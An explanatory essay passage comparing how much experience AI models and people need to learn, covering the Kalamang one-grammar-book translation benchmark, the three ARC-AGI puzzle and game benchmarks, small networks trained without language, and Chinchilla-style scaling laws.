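The model can also write notes and read them in later sessions. This works well for facts and instructions, such as a customer's preferences or the steps for releasing a piece of software. It works less well for skills that are hard to put into words, because the notes contain only what the model managed to describe.

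Developers could also let the weights change during use. *Nested Learning* (2025) defines in-context learning as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context, which doesn't require frozen weights. Dherin and colleagues' result also makes the boundary between in-context learning and training look less sharp, since a prompt already acts like a temporary change to the weights. But making that change permanent is harder than showing that an equivalent one exists. In ordinary training, a network learns little from each pass through a text, and, as Buckman noted, teaching it one skill can damage another. If developers solve these problems, each session will change the weights the next one starts with, and a fair count of a model's experience in a job will have to include all its earlier sessions, as it would for an employee.

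## Learning Kalamang from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off western New Guinea. The language barely appears online, so a model that can translate it should have learned to do so mostly from its prompt. Patel used Kalamang as his example when he argued to Chollet that larger models generalize efficiently.

In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues test how well a language model can translate Kalamang using a 573-page grammar by the linguist Eline Visser. The model also gets a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, according to *Cartridges* (2025). It then translates 50 other sentences in each direction. Few models at the time could fit the whole book in context, so the researchers also prepared extracts of about 50,000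 and 100,000 tokens.

Tanzer also took the test, to provide a human score. According to *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter article about the benchmark, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated over several weeks, with the sentence pairs and the internet for reference.

### The score and Google's result

The benchmark uses a score called chrF, which compares a translation with a reference translation letter by letter. It looks at every string of one to six letters. If $P$ is the average share of the translation's strings that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the average share of the reference's strings that also occur in the translation, then

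$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

If the reference is "He is sick" and a model writes "He is not sick", then $P$ is 0.34, $R$ is 0.49 and the score is about 45, even though the translation means the opposite of the reference.

Tanzer scored 57.0 from English into Kalamang and 51.6 from Kalamang into English. The best models of 2023 scored 45.8 and 44.7.

In February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a context of up to a million tokens, enough for the whole grammar book. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that it learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person learning from the same content. *The One and a Half Gemini* quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who gave the model's score as 58.3 and said that its translations were almost random without the materials. Computer Weekly reported a rating of 4.36 out of 6 for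 translation into English, but the announcement's claim that the model matched a person covered only translation into Kalamang.

Gemini's lead of 1.3 points over Tanzer is too small to mean much. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that two systems must differ by about 3 points before 90% of people agree on which is better. The paper also describes the test sentences as short and easy, and notes that Google had the human learner, who isn't fluent in Kalamang, rate both Gemini's translations and the learner's own.

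### Explanations and examples

A grammar book contains explanations of how the language works and translated sentences that illustrate each point. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the one in Google's announcement. They used chrF++, a version of the score that also compares whole words, so their figures aren't comparable with Tanzer's 57.0.

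| Materials in the prompt | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Whole book, word list and extra sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's example sentences, word list and extra sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

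The last two rows differ by 84,000 words, nearly all of them explanation. Adding those words raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 3 points and lowered the score for translation into English by half a point. The word list alone accounts for over half of the total improvement into Kalamang.

Vocabulary seems to explain most of the rest. Across 17 prompts, the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt accounted for about 85% of the variation in the score. The explanations on their own doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, but they quote a lot of Kalamang, including 35% of the words in the test.

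This partly supports Chollet, who had assumed that Gemini was applying a template from its training. A model that looks up words and adapts similar sentences has learned something from the prompt, but not the grammar as Visser describes it. But Gemini could make some use of grammar in other tasks. When it had to distinguish real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones, a summary of the language's main features raised its accuracy by up to 3 points over the book's examples alone.

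Aycock and colleagues also took a much smaller network that Meta had trained to translate among 200 languages, and trained it further for about an hour on the book's example sentences, of which there are about 1,200. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, while Gemini scored 26.6 with the same sentences in its prompt. So in-context learning isn't always more sample-efficient than ordinary training. A network can also learn a lot from that many sentences through ordinary training if earlier training has prepared it for the task.

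A later model did better but showed the same pattern. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) gave the Kalamang test to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and scored it with ordinary chrF. The model got 17.4 with no materials, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with translated sentences, and 58.2 with both. Adding the grammar to the sentences gained 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3.

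### Languages that nobody speaks

*The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that Visser's book is online, and Aycock and colleagues note that the test sentences have been online since 2020. Models do so badly without the materials that they can't have memorized much. Still, using an invented language removes the doubt about memorization, and it lets researchers leave out the examples.

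Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) did both in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. They generated pairs of artificial languages, each pair defined by a list of rules. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, while another might pair a made-up word with its made-up translation. The prompt contained the rules and a sentence to translate, and only exact translations counted as correct.

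GPT-5 was almost perfect when the grammar was very small and the sentence very short. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar grew toward the several thousand rules a human language needs, and also fell for sentences of more than 20 words. Verb endings and less common scripts caused trouble, but a different word order did not. The models most often made vocabulary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong word or inventing one. Scores based on overlap, like chrF, made the translations look much better than they were.

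So a model can translate from rules alone, which the Kalamang results had left in doubt, but it becomes unreliable well before there are enough rules to make up a real language. The rules were also written in a notation close to the one programmers use to define programming languages, so GPT-5 had probably seen many grammars in this form, even though it had never seen these languages.

Liu and colleagues made their test more like learning a foreign language. They invented Camlang, a language whose features all occur in human languages but never in this combination, and wrote a grammar book and a dictionary for it. They translated multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge into Camlang. With the book and dictionary, GPT-5 answered 47% of the Camlang questions correctly and a person answered 87%. GPT-5 scored 98% on the same questions in English, and guessing would score 20%.

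Only one person took part, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. But a 40-point gap is hard to dismiss, and it is very different from the near tie on Kalamang. The type of test may partly explain the difference, since someone who misses a "not" can still get a decent chrF score but will probably choose the wrong answer to a question. Both sets of results are for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so they probably understate what the best models can do now.

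### Counting the words

The full set of Kalamang materials has about 113,000 words, counting punctuation marks, according to Aycock and colleagues. Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 1.5's pretraining text, so the table uses the 15 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 3, a model from the same year. For the person, the table uses Patel's estimate of 200 million words by adulthood.

| Where the count starts | Model | Person | Model's total divided by person's |
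|---|---|---|---|
| At the grammar book | 113,000 | 113,000 | 1 |
| At random weights, or at birth | 15 trillion | 200 million | 75,000 |

The Kalamang materials are too small to visibly change the second row. If we count the model's words from random weights and the person's from the book, the model needed about 130 million times as many words as the person. If we instead count the person's words from birth and the model's from the book, the person needed about 1,800 times as many as the model.

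The first row assumes that Tanzer and the model each read everything once. At 240 words a minute, that takes about eight hours, so Tanzer's ten hours or more would cover roughly one reading. Tanzer's weeks of looking things up afterward add an unknown amount of reading. The model might process the materials again for each of the 100 test sentences, about 11 million words in all, unless the software saves and reuses the results of the first reading.

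A child who hears 30,000 words a day hears 113,000 in less than four days, but no child would be translating Kalamang after four days in a village on the Karas Islands. The book conveys so much in so few words because Visser explains in English what the Kalamang words mean and how they fit together, which helps only a reader who already knows English. The first row therefore measures the amount of text needed to add Kalamang to English and excludes the text needed to learn English.

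For that narrower purpose, starting both counts at the book is reasonable. Tanzer and Gemini had both already learned English well enough for the task from earlier experience. The equal totals don't measure how efficiently either of them learned it.

### Who else could read the book

A bilingual five-year-old would start learning Kalamang already knowing two languages and that one thing can have two names. The child couldn't read the grammar book but could learn from the neighbors, and after hearing millions of words would probably speak Kalamang far better than Tanzer or Gemini.

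Visser wrote the grammar for linguists, not for people who want to learn Kalamang. A linguist already knows what a postposition is and how to read the word-by-word analyses under the examples. An educated adult without this training would have to learn these things along the way, perhaps from the internet, which Tanzer could use.

A pretrained model brings some of the linguist's knowledge and a good deal of Indonesian, from which Kalamang has borrowed words. It can also consult any page of the book in an instant. Knowing Indonesian doesn't always help, though. In one of Aycock and colleagues' examples, Gemini translated "Camat", a person's name, as "District Officer", which is what the word means in Indonesian.

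The phrase "the same content" was therefore accurate for little beyond the Kalamang materials. Tanzer had weeks to work, and Aycock and colleagues add that a person can learn from the test sentences while translating them. But Gemini had been trained on far more languages than Tanzer knew. It isn't clear which of them had the advantage overall.

Shaw and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison on Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers in central Africa but little text online. They scanned a printed grammar that nobody had digitized, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have read it in training. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 sentences using the grammar and a dictionary. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences twice, once with the whole grammar and once with only the grammar's example sentences. It had a dictionary both times.

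The linguist scored 19.3 on chrF. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the example sentences and 17.7 with the whole grammar. Judges also compared these translations with ones by native speakers, on a scale where 100% would mean that they chose both equally often. For accuracy of meaning, the linguist got 27% and GPT-4.1 with the examples got 29%, a difference well within the margin of error. For fluency, they got 12% and 15%.

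The model did about as well as the linguist with the same book, but neither learned much Kanuri. The Kanuri sentences were harder than those in the Kalamang test, and some used specialized terms that a grammar book wouldn't cover. A chrF score in the high fifties on short sentences doesn't show that Gemini, or Tanzer, had learned Kalamang in the ordinary sense.

### Training a model to use a grammar book

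Linguists have to learn to use reference grammars, and models can also get better at it. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion weights to translate 11 languages, not including Kalamang. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, similar sentences with translations and, for some languages, passages from a grammar. The training rewarded translations with high chrF scores.

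Practice on those languages raised the model's score from English into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. Without the materials in the prompt, the practised model scored only 16.9, so it had become better at using a dictionary and examples rather than learned Kalamang. In separate runs, removing only the dictionary lowered the score by 8.4 points and removing only the grammar passages lowered it by 1.5, which fits what Aycock and colleagues found.

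Šnajdr and colleagues also trained a second copy on the same sentences in the usual way, by having it imitate the correct translations. This copy was better at languages it had practised, but on Kalamang and four other new languages it averaged 9 points, compared with 18 for the original model and 27 for the copy that learned from rewards.

In Chollet's terms, training by imitation mostly gave the model knowledge priors about particular languages, while training with rewards gave it something closer to a meta-learning prior. Both copies of the model trained on the same text, so we can't tell from a list of what a model has read how much of its training to count as knowledge and how much as an ability to learn.

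## The ARC-AGI puzzles with and without pretraining on the bill

A model could learn Kalamang from a book only because it already knew English. Chollet published the ARC-AGI puzzles with his 2019 definition of intelligence and designed them to require as little prior knowledge as possible. If the design works, a model that has read trillions of tokens should have no great advantage, and the scores should mostly reflect how well each test-taker learns. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since replaced the puzzles twice. AI systems have gone from solving almost none of the first version to beating the typical human player at the third.

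### One puzzle and the rule behind all of them

A puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets one more first grid and has to produce its partner. Here is a pair in that style, written in the number codes that language models receive, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

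```
First grid        Second grid
0 0 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0       0 3 3 3 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0       0 3 4 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0       0 3 3 3 0 0
0 0 0 0 3 0       0 0 0 0 3 0
0 0 0 3 0 0       0 0 0 3 0 0
```

The rule is to fill with yellow any space that green squares completely enclose. The two loose green squares near the bottom enclose nothing, so the squares around them stay black. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30 and use ten colors. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to the benchmark's most recent launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

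Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing one answer doesn't help with the next. This puzzle requires knowing what a shape is and that a closed shape has an inside. Chollet wanted all the puzzles to require only what people seem to be born knowing about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He also wrote that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test."

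Taken literally, this condition excludes a model trained on the web if pretraining counts as prior knowledge. If pretraining counts as experience, the model can take the test, but a fair result would have to account for all the text it was trained on. ARC Prize's leaderboard lists each system's score and running cost but not its training data, so the published scores don't strictly follow either reading.

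A reasonable defense of the leaderboard is that Chollet's formula counts only task-relevant knowledge as a prior, and knowing the capital of Peru doesn't help solve puzzles made of colored squares. The launch paper even claims that no previously learned knowledge helps with ARC-AGI-1. That was easier to believe in 2019, before the benchmark became famous and people posted many ARC puzzles, solutions and puzzle-generating programs online. A model trained on such material has very relevant prior knowledge. Requiring test takers to have no relevant learned knowledge would also exclude adult humans, who know far more about shapes and puzzles than a newborn does.

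### From GPT-3 to o3

For years, extra pretraining raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 very little. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024, though developers had greatly increased the amount of training text in between. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024.

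Two methods then raised scores quickly by changing what a system does with the examples in each puzzle. In test-time training, the system adjusts a network's weights on those examples before answering. This method reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. In the other method, a language model reasons at length in writing. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% within the organizers' cost limit and 88% with 172 times as much computing.

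Pretraining alone was not enough to do well on the original puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly on them in March 2026. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which was within the rules because Chollet had published them for that purpose.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve each puzzle. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that the leading language models at first scored only a few percent. ARC Prize's 2025 review reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% by December. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%.

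### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys or click on a square. The game changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The models' instructions at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise covered only how to reply.

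The designers avoided numbers, letters, pictures of real things such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. ARC Prize keeps 110 games private for testing and has published 25 easier ones as a demonstration.

The score depends on the number of actions a model needs the first time it plays. For each level that it completes,

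$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for that level and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. A model that takes fewer actions than people gets a small bonus, which can make up for a weaker level but can't raise its score for the game above the maximum. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

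The human figure comes from members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that, for each game, some people can solve it. The human figure for each level is roughly the median among the players who completed it, which makes the standard somewhat harder to beat than if it included those who gave up.

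At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led the tested models with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of a five-level game, as efficiently as a human, would score 6.7% on that game. Opus 4.6's score is equivalent to doing this in one game out of 13 and failing the rest.

Scores then rose faster than on either earlier version. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in early July 2026, Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 at 99.95% at the start of September. GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November.

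### Two setups, thirty points apart

The highest scores come from what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter setup. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the Provider Adapter setup and 70.3% in the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard setup, at 81.2%.

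ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing models because it treats them all alike. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* points out that commercial developers normally tune the surrounding software to each model. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing a model with a person. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and few would do well if they forgot everything but their notes after each move. So some of the 30 points probably reflect forgetting, and are weak evidence of how much a model has to see before it understands a game.

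ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the most direct comparison with people. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they won. This still holds for systems that try actions mostly blindly, but once Astra had worked out a game's rules, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, or better.

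Astra often wrote its notes in a compact code of its own that recorded where objects were, what each control did, and which moves to make next. ARC Prize doesn't count reasoning as an action, so a model can examine a hundred possible moves in its notes and then make only the best one. The human testers could also think before moving, but they had no scratch pad.

The model did cost much more than the human testers. Its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. The testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

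In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but didn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals that the real world often lacks. The launch paper had defined the target as whatever gap remains between AI and people, so a perfect score was always going to lead to another test. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

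### Practice on similar games

ARC Prize describes action efficiency as a measure of "how much experience with an environment was required". The count begins at the first move, so anything the player learned earlier counts as prior knowledge. A developer can therefore raise a model's score without making it learn any faster, by training it on thousands of similar games beforehand.

The launch paper says this probably happened with the grid puzzles, perhaps unintentionally. During a test, Gemini 3 referred to color 3 as green and color 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. ARC uses these codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained any codes. The paper also describes how developers could mass-produce practice material by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, there would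 be few kinds of puzzle the model hadn't practised.

The evidence from the games is less direct. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with familiar mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less common way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning said one would expect this pattern from training on that kind of game, though the results can't show what data Anthropic used.

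Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games while losing badly overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, though by far less. The Decoder adds that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have prepared for the format. That timing is a reason to suspect practice, but every general improvement Anthropic made in those months also came after the release.

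The amount of pretraining can't explain the rise by itself. In October 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, even though DeepSeek pretrained this family of models on tens of trillions of tokens. The gap between it and the models near 100% most likely comes from later training with rewards, but the companies haven't published how much of that training involved games.

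The launch paper gives an example of how much preparation can help. Researchers at Duke University built software to help models with three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the others. The software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but left it at 0% in another. Its human designers had evidently supplied strategies that suited only some games. ARC Prize can keep such software off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect what a company trained a model on. Its policy is to report systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, a condition that is much looser than Chollet's original one about extensive priors and harder to check.

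### Networks that never read a word

A few researchers have tried to solve the grid puzzles without language pretraining. The most extreme system is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. Its network has about 76,000 weights, according to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), so it is around a million times smaller than Patel's 70-billion-weight example. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

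CompressARC treats a puzzle as a file to compress. The network generates all the puzzle's grids from a short internal code, and its penalty is the length of that code plus the number of bits needed to correct its mistakes in the grids it is given. The penalty doesn't include mistakes in the missing grid, so the network can fill that grid with anything. A description that captures the puzzle's rule is shorter than one that lists every square separately, and if training finds the shorter description, the rule also produces the missing grid.

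CompressARC solves about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, about 34% of the easier training puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize notes that it uses no pretraining or outside data. A score of 20% is low by 2026 standards, but GPT-3's successors needed four years and trillions of training tokens to reach it.

The network still has some prior knowledge. Liao and Gu built it so that swapping two colors, or rotating or reflecting every grid, doesn't change how it handles a puzzle. They also gave it operations that carry information along rows, columns and diagonals. These choices encode much of what Chollet means by basic geometry. Since the weights start out random, all of the network's prior knowledge has to fit into its program code, like the priors of PFLM.

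The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is larger, with about 7 million weights, and does more training in advance. The network keeps a draft of the answer and a working memory, updates the memory several times, uses it to improve the draft, and repeats the cycle up to 16 times. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% for a simplified version. Both versions get two guesses per puzzle.

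For ARC-AGI-1, the model trained on the 800 public puzzles and on 160 puzzles from a related collection, ConceptARC. Some of the public puzzles were also used to test it, and for those it trained on the worked examples but not the answers. If a puzzle has four pairs of grids and each grid has 150 squares on average, the training set comes to about 1.2 million colored squares. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 13 million times as many tokens.

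But the Tiny Recursive Model went through its puzzles 100,000 times, compared with 450 passes for the BabyLM winner. It saw versions with the colors swapped or the grids turned, about 115 billion squares in all. Although the collection of puzzles is small, this repetition adds up to a lot of experience under Chollet's formula.

This advance training is itself pretraining, on puzzles instead of text. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares the Tiny Recursive Model with VARC, a network that processes the puzzles as images. Removing the earlier training and keeping only the training on each test puzzle especially hurt the Tiny Recursive Model's performance, while VARC remained competitive. Networks that start without language can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on earlier puzzles.

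In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half and matched the Tiny Recursive Model's original score. Vakde thinks ARC needs few priors because every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. So a network trained on these thousand puzzles has learned from very little data, but someone selected that data to teach what the test requires.

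Some puzzles can also be solved without any training. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for a short rule, guided by hand-written detectors for features such as shapes and symmetry. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, more than the Tiny Recursive Model did, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Nearly all of its advantage is prior knowledge in the most literal sense, since Case and Danger wrote that knowledge into the program themselves.

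No small system has come close to the large models overall. Faisal reports a score of 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard for a model with 76 million weights trained from scratch, compared with 95.8% for GPT-6.2. The gap may well mean that pretraining on text supplies something these puzzles need, even though they contain no language, or the large models may just have had more practice on puzzles.

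### What the human players brought with them

ARC Prize compares an unprepared model to a person who walks into its test center for the first time. That person is an adult, and a 30-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 175,000 waking hours. The median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game took 8.1 minutes. Counting from birth instead of from the first move would therefore multiply the player's time by about 1.3 million.

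Those 175,000 hours would make no difference, and it would be right to leave them out, if the games needed only what people are born with, but some of what the games require is clearly learned. One public game gives the player three lives, a convention familiar from older video games. All the games have levels that get harder, and players can use a winning move in one level to guess what to try in the next. Testers also played about nine games in a 90-minute session, so many of them had practised with the format before reaching a given game.

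An older experiment measured how much familiar cues help people. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, which they finished in about two minutes. The researchers then made versions that hid familiar cues or contradicted players' expectations, for example by replacing recognizable objects with meaningless blocks or disguising which surfaces a character could stand on. With enough of these cues gone, people took more than 20 minutes. A program that learned by trial and error was much less affected, because it started with little prior knowledge.

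A tenfold difference in speed, from the same people in essentially the same game, is strong evidence that a count starting at the first move credits a player with earlier learning. ARC-AGI-3 may have less of this problem, because its designers removed the keys, ladders and doors. But Dubey and colleagues found that the most general expectations mattered most, such as that the screen contains distinct objects and that things that look alike behave alike. Chollet considers knowledge of objects innate and leaves it in the test on purpose. The experiment can't settle whether that knowledge is innate, because all its players had grown up among objects.

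Children are a better test, because they have had less time to learn. *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) compared children, adults and language models on simplified ARC puzzles. Children and adults both beat most of the models of the time. But young children often answered by copying part of the puzzle, and the models made the same kind of mistake. If ARC required only inborn knowledge, young children shouldn't have needed to guess this way. Either they hadn't yet learned something they needed, or their brains weren't mature enough to use what they knew, and comparing age groups can't show which.

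### Who is more efficient

Every solver gets the same few examples for each ARC-AGI puzzle, so counting experience only from the start of the puzzle gives them all the same total, even though their scores differ.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Training data before the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | None |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | About 960 puzzles, in many altered versions |
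| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | Unpublished, but probably trillions of tokens |

GPT-6.2 is the best learner by a wide margin if only the examples count as experience. If all earlier data count too, CompressARC is extraordinarily efficient on the puzzles it can solve. But it never solves the other 80%, and Chollet's formula compares learners that reach the same level of skill, so its lack of earlier data gives it no advantage on those puzzles.

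On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra is about twice as efficient as the typical successful human player if we count only actions. The result reverses if we count every word a person has encountered since birth and every word a model has trained on since its weights were random. By that count, DeepSeek's model used 165,000 times as many words as an adult, and OpenAI has given no indication that it trains on much less. Adding a few hundred game actions wouldn't noticeably change either total.

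The second comparison is probably too harsh on the model here. Most web text has nothing to do with moving colored blocks around a grid, so Chollet's formula would leave it out. The player's experience is unusually relevant, because a 30-year-old has spent decades pushing, stacking and dodging things and watching what happens. A word count roughly measures what both learners used to learn a language, but for these games it omits most of what the person learned from, as well as however many practice games the model's developers gave it.

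## Scaling curves and forecasts under each reading

Since 2018, developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger and pretraining them on more text. If that text counts as experience, a model trained on more of it gains skill from the extra data but need not learn more efficiently than the old one. If the text counts as prior knowledge, adding more should produce a model that needs less data to learn a new task. Research on scaling, which measures how performance changes with network size and the amount of text, can test parts of both claims.

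### A formula for the loss

A network's loss is its average penalty per token on text it hasn't seen before. Scaling researchers usually measure it in nats, each worth about 1.44 of the bits used in the introduction. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

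$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can remove, because people's choice of words is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

A network with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, has a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.34, or about 2.39. The table shows how many tokens larger networks would need to reach the same loss.

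| Weights | Tokens needed | Computation, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 2 |
| 100 billion | 12 billion | 12 |
| 100 trillion (one per connection in a human brain) | 8 billion | 8,000 |

Larger networks are more sample-efficient even if we count every pretraining token as experience. A developer who makes a network bigger uses more computation to reach the same skill with less data. This counts against the view that scaling improves skill only by using more data.

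Making the network larger soon stops saving much text, though. The last term of the formula depends only on the amount of text, so even an infinitely large network would need 7.9 billion tokens, and the largest possible saving is a factor of about 13. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 after finding problems with the original fit, and got a factor of about 17. If the formula holds for networks the size of a brain, size alone explains only a small part of the gap between models and people. Nobody knows whether it does, since the largest network used in the fit had about 16 billion weights.

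The effect of adding text without making the network bigger fits the experience reading much better. Each tenfold increase in text lowers the loss by about half as much as the one before. Going from 100 billion tokens to a trillion lowers it by 0.16, and going from a trillion to 10 trillion lowers it by 0.09.

It is less clear whether a larger network learns more from each token. In the formula, an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for networks of any size, and the larger network's loss is lower by a fixed margin. But all networks start out guessing, with about the same loss, so the larger one must have learned more per token early in training, before the range that the formula covers. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes the same pattern, in which loss falls more steeply with data for larger networks.

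Comparing a model's loss with a person's is also risky. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it is far worse at most things people use language for. A child who speaks well after hearing 50 million words might still have a very high loss.

### How much text to use

In their 2020 paper on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger networks reach a given loss with fewer tokens, and concluded that developers with more computation should use most of it to train larger networks. Ajeya Cotra relied on this work in a forecast, where she assumed that the data a network needs grows as $N^{0.8}$, with $N$ being its number of parameters. According to her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should instead grow in proportion to $N$. A network ten times as large would need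 about 6.3 times as much text under the earlier rule and ten times as much under the later one.

DeepMind tested the new rule with two models that used about the same amount of computation. Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on almost every test, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher. By the same formula, a model of Gopher's size could have matched Chinchilla's loss with about 750 billion tokens, roughly half as many as Chinchilla used, but training it would have taken about twice the computation.

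If pretraining counts as experience, the 2022 revision therefore produced better models that look like worse learners. The revision also shows that token counts partly reflect prices. Developers used more text than they had to because text was cheap and computation was expensive. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on more than 200 tokens per weight, compared with Chinchilla's 20. A small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a larger one with the same loss.

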